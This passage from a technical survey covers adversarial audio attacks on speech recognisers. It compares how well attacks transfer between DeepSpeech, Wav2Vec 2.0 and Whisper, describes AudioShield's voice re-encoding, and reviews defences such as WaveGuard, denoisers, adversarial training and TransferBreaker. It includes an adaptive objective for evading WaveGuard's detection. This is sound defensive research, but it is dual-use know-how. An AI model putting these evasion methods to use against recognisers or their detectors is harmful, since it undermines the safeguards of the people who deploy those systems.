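| 1 s | 35.6% | 19.1% | 51% | 21.2% | 12.0% | 52% |
| 2 s | 32.7% | 19.0% | 55% | 25.2% | 3.9% | 8% |
| 3 s | 22.7% | 11.6% | 46% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 43% |
| 4 s | 20.6% | 9.1% | 38% | 15.0% | 6.7% | 37% |

The attack built on Wav2Vec 2.0 did more harm on the other model mainly because it was stronger to begin with. Except with the two-second prefix, both attacks kept about the same share of their damage when transferred. Xie and colleagues instead conclude that attacks built on Wav2Vec 2.0 transfer better, and suggest that its training gives it weak points that other models share. Against the small version of Whisper, all four kinds of attack left the error rate within about 1.5 points of the 4% measured on clean audio.

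Chiquier and colleagues' network, trained against DeepSpeech, raised the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0 from 3.8% to 28.0%, while white noise with the same cap raised it only to 3.9%. The version that Xie and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison did far less damage to Wav2Vec 2.0, even though they trained it against that model. The three-second window explains only part of this gap, which is another reason to doubt the rebuilt version.

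Targeted attacks transfer much less well. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) got a transfer rate of 0% with DeepSpeech, whichever parts of the recogniser they removed or changed. To find the cause, they built a recogniser for nine spoken digits, small enough for some attacks to transfer, and trained five copies with the same data and settings. They computed 4,050 perturbed clips, without a cap on loudness, and counted how often another copy also returned the attacker's digit. They then changed one thing at a time.

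| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the fixed frequency analysis | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the clip instead of one per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

A recurrent layer carries information from frame to frame, so a small difference between two models can grow as the audio continues. A targeted attacker needs the label for every frame to be correct. If each character had a 95% chance of surviving the change of model, a whole 20-character sentence would survive 36% of the time, and a 100-character sentence less than 1% of the time. Changed characters help an untargeted attacker because they add errors. The jump to 99% with a single label also means that successful transfer between command classifiers is weak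 evidence about transfer between transcription models.

Newer recognisers lack some of these obstacles. Wav2Vec 2.0, for example, has no recurrent layers and learns its own frequency analysis. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2023), which Abdullah co-wrote, reports that targeted attacks do transfer between recognisers that were first trained on unlabelled speech. Transfer is easier still between a public model and a private version of it. *TransferBreaker* reports that perturbations computed on the public model still worked after the private version had received up to 1,000 hours of further training.

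Attacks built on CTC models generally leave Whisper unharmed, but AudioShield is an exception. Jin and colleagues computed it on DeepSpeech2, and it made Whisper large-v3 get at least half of the characters wrong in 85% of recordings. The rate was between 78% and 91% for four commercial services and 77% for Qwen-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. AudioShield rebuilds the entire voice instead of adding a quiet sound, so it can change far more of the signal. Jin and colleagues also tested an added universal perturbation, which they computed with Neekhara and colleagues' method. It succeeded on only 24% of recordings for Whisper, but on 75% for the Chinese service iFlytek.

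These studies differ too much to show which level of information produces attacks that transfer best to other recognisers, and none of them compared the three levels under equal conditions. A universal attack has to exploit weak points that many recordings share, which might make it more likely to transfer. It clearly matters a great deal whether the attacker needs an exact transcript or only needs to cause errors.

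### Detecting an attack by changing the audio

WaveGuard, the defence by Hussain and colleagues, relies on the fragility of many perturbations. It transcribes the incoming audio x, changes the audio slightly with a function g, and transcribes it again. If the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold,

CER( M(x), M(g(x)) ) > threshold

it reports an attack. CER is the character error rate. Clean speech usually gives much the same text both times, but a small change to attacked speech often breaks the perturbation.

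Hussain and colleagues tried five changes to the audio. Three are simple: rounding each sample to fewer levels, lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. The other two discard most of the waveform and rebuild it from a compact description, either of the energy in 80 frequency bands or of the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract.

In tests on 100 recordings per attack, the defence classified between 95% and 100% correctly for three full-waveform attacks, including the one that Qin and colleagues had made robust to simulated rooms. For a universal perturbation, which is made without knowledge of the speech, it classified 83% to 92% correctly. A targeted attack replaces the sentence with an unrelated one, so breaking the attack changes the whole transcript. An untargeted universal attack leaves more of the original text in place, so breaking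 it changes the transcript less and the attack is harder to detect.

A prefix-observing attack might be even harder to detect this way. If it damages only three seconds of a ten-second recording, most of the two transcripts will agree whatever happens in those three seconds. Comparing the transcripts piece by piece would solve this, but Hussain and colleagues didn't test the attack or this version of the defence.

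An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the search:

minimise c‖δ‖² + c₁ · ℓ(x + δ, t) + c₂ · ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

The perturbation has to produce the target t both before and after the change. Hussain and colleagues report that, without adding clearly audible noise, this attack could not easily get past the two defences that rebuild the speech. Their adaptive attack was full-waveform and targeted, and producing a chosen transcript is harder than causing arbitrary errors.

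A voice assistant only needs to detect an attack, because it can refuse a suspicious command. Someone transcribing a meeting, or eavesdropping on one, needs the correct text, which detection does not recover. *TransferBreaker* says that cleaning the audio first often fails to recover it and can make the recogniser worse on ordinary speech.

### Denoising and adversarial training

A denoiser is a network meant to remove everything except the voice before recognition. Adversarial training instead trains the recogniser on attacked speech with the correct transcripts. Chiquier and colleagues tested both, and also added a language model that steers DeepSpeech towards real words and likely sentences. The table gives the WER with the perturbation capped at 0.8% of the speech's peak.

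| Recogniser | Clean | PGD on earlier speech | Forecast perturbation | PGD on the complete recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.3% | 20.5% | 80.2% | 100.9% |
| With a language model | 9.6% | 17.2% | 87.6% | 100.5% |
| With a denoiser | 12.1% | 27.7% | 47.0% | 28.0% |
| After adversarial training | 18.7% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 82.8% |

The language model helped on clean speech but made the forecast attack more damaging by this measure, because it split nonsense words into two real words each, which added insertions.

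The denoiser roughly halved the damage from the forecast, from 69 points above the clean rate to 35. Chiquier and colleagues retrained their network with the denoiser in place, so the network could learn sounds that the denoiser doesn't remove. They also seem to have included the denoiser when running PGD, since they used 30 rounds instead of ten and report that each run took longer. PGD still reached only 28.0% with the complete recording.

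As in Xie and colleagues' comparison, the likely reason is that PGD's search was weak. PGD did almost as well when the perturbation was computed from earlier speech (27.7%), so its search apparently made little use of the words the perturbation covered. The trained network may have done better because it had learned from many recordings how to get past the denoiser, while PGD started from scratch on each one.

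For adversarial training, half of each batch was clean speech and half was speech perturbed by a three-step PGD attack. The damage from the forecast attack fell to 34 points, even though the recogniser had trained on full-waveform perturbations, so robustness to attacks that use the full waveform carried over to one that doesn't. Clean WER rose from 11.3% to 18.7%. It is unclear whether the attacker adapted, because Chiquier and colleagues write in one place that they retrained their network against the hardened recogniser, and in another that the attack worked without retraining. If they did not retrain it, an adaptive attacker could probably push WER above the 52.5% they measured.

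### Protecting a fine-tuned model

The defence in *TransferBreaker* (2026) is for organisations that adapt a public recogniser and keep the result private. An attacker will probably compute perturbations on the public model, so the organisation can concentrate on those. For small perturbations of size ε, ordinary adversarial training minimises approximately

E[ℓ] + ε · E[‖∇ℓ‖]

where ℓ is the private model's loss and ∇ℓ its gradient. This makes the model less sensitive in every direction, which is a lot to ask of a large recogniser. The new method replaces the second term with ε · E[∇ℓ · u], where u is the direction that most damages the public model. The private model then only has to become insensitive to changes in that direction.

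The method also keeps the private model's internal representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of the same speech before the attack. Together, these steps protect poorly against an attacker who trains a substitute with the same defence. *TransferBreaker* therefore adds training examples based on the gradients of both models. This helps against this attacker but weakens protection against the simple attack, although the second step partly restores it.

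The complete method reduced the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%. The undefended models averaged 16.4% on clean speech. The attacks were full-waveform and untargeted. A universal or forecast perturbation computed on the public model would exploit some of the same weak points, so the defence might also reduce its effect, but this would have to be tested separately. The other 2026 defence discussed earlier, Pizarro and colleagues' change of numerical precision, also has results only for full-waveform attacks.

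### Speakers who attack the recogniser themselves

Chiquier et al. and Jin et al. both want to keep software from transcribing private conversations, so the speaker is the attacker and the eavesdropper's recogniser is the victim. This attacker knows much more than a stranger with a loudspeaker. They know when they will start speaking, may have written down what they will say, and can train a network on their own voice. They can also wear a microphone close to the mouth, which would pick up their voice far more strongly than the perturbation and make it easier to keep listening during the attack.

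On a call, the speaker can go further and change the voice before sending it. AudioShield computes

x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

The encoder E turns speech x into a compact code, the program adds a fixed δ to this code, and the decoder D turns the sum back into speech. Jin and colleagues trained δ so that DeepSpeech2 would transcribe any speech as a harmless phrase such as "open the door". They also pulled δ towards the code for that phrase, which raised the success rate on iFlytek from 55% to 80%. During a call, the program picks at random from several δs trained this way.

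Jin and colleagues call the perturbation universal because δ does not depend on the speech. But the change in the waveform, D(E(x) + δ) − x, depends on all of x, so the program needs the complete piece of speech to produce it. The program uses this full information to rebuild the voice, not to choose a better δ. The subtraction objection to universal sounds does not apply directly, because there is no fixed waveform to subtract.

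In the live test, a Bluetooth loudspeaker played ten recordings to a laptop 50 centimetres away, and the laptop altered the speech and passed it on. AudioShield succeeded in 35 of 40 cases across four commercial recognisers, which is the 87.5% mentioned earlier. In a separate test over Zoom, its success rate was 80%. In a larger comparison of rooms, devices and sound sources, its success rate averaged 76%, but results ranged from two to ten successes out of ten. The results are promising for calls, though ten recordings is a small sample and nobody was speaking live.

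The person at the other end still has to understand the speech. Forty-nine listeners rated AudioShield's quality 2.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for three added universal perturbations. The ratings measure quality, not how many words listeners understood, which Chiquier and colleagues' transcription test measured more directly.

An eavesdropper can also try to counter AudioShield. Smoothing the audio or lowering its sampling rate hardly helped, and passing it through the same encoder and decoder again made the speech unintelligible even to people. A more effective countermeasure was a detector that compared the transcript of the first three quarters of a recording with the same part of the full transcript. It would rank a protected recording as more suspicious than a clean one about 88% of the time. Jin and colleagues did not include adversarial training among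 the countermeasures they tested, but their code is public, so an eavesdropper could run AudioShield on speech with known transcripts and train a recogniser on the result.

Protecting privacy is therefore harder than causing a single error. An eavesdropper who keeps the recording can try several recognisers or wait for a better one, while the speaker cannot change a perturbation already in it. Chiquier and colleagues' attack was much weaker against Wav2Vec 2.0, which shows how much protection a change of recogniser can remove.

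### Which attack is possible where

A two-second command is over before Chiquier and colleagues' forecasting attack would start its first perturbation, so a universal or prepended sound is more practical for short commands. Meetings provide enough speech, but the speakers change. After each change, the network's two-second input still contains the previous voice, and in Chiquier and colleagues' test, perturbations computed from another speaker's recording did much less damage. In the table, "digital" means the researchers added the perturbation to a file or data stream, and "physical" means they played it through the air.

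| Setting | Possible levels | Main limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | All three, with full-waveform the obvious choice | Unknown recogniser, compression, detection | Digital: Carlini and Wagner; *TransferBreaker* |
| Replayed recording | All three, with full-waveform the obvious choice | Loudspeaker, room, distance, suspicion of listeners | Physical: Yakura and Sakuma at 50 cm; Jin and colleagues at 10–50 cm |
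| Live command | Universal, including prepended sounds; prefix-observing only with a very short delay | Little time, unknown start and volume | Physical for universal sounds at 10–30 cm, mostly with replayed commands; digital for Gong and colleagues' prefix-observing attack |
| Meeting transcription | Universal and prefix-observing in the room; full-waveform with access to the stored file | Distance to the microphone, changes of speaker, later use of a better recogniser | Mostly digital; Chiquier and colleagues give a few physical examples without error rates |
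| Phone call | Universal and prefix-observing from the room; full information about each piece of speech if the caller's software can hold it back | Delay, speech quality, unknown recogniser | Digital alteration of speech recorded through the air: Jin and colleagues at 50 cm and over Zoom |
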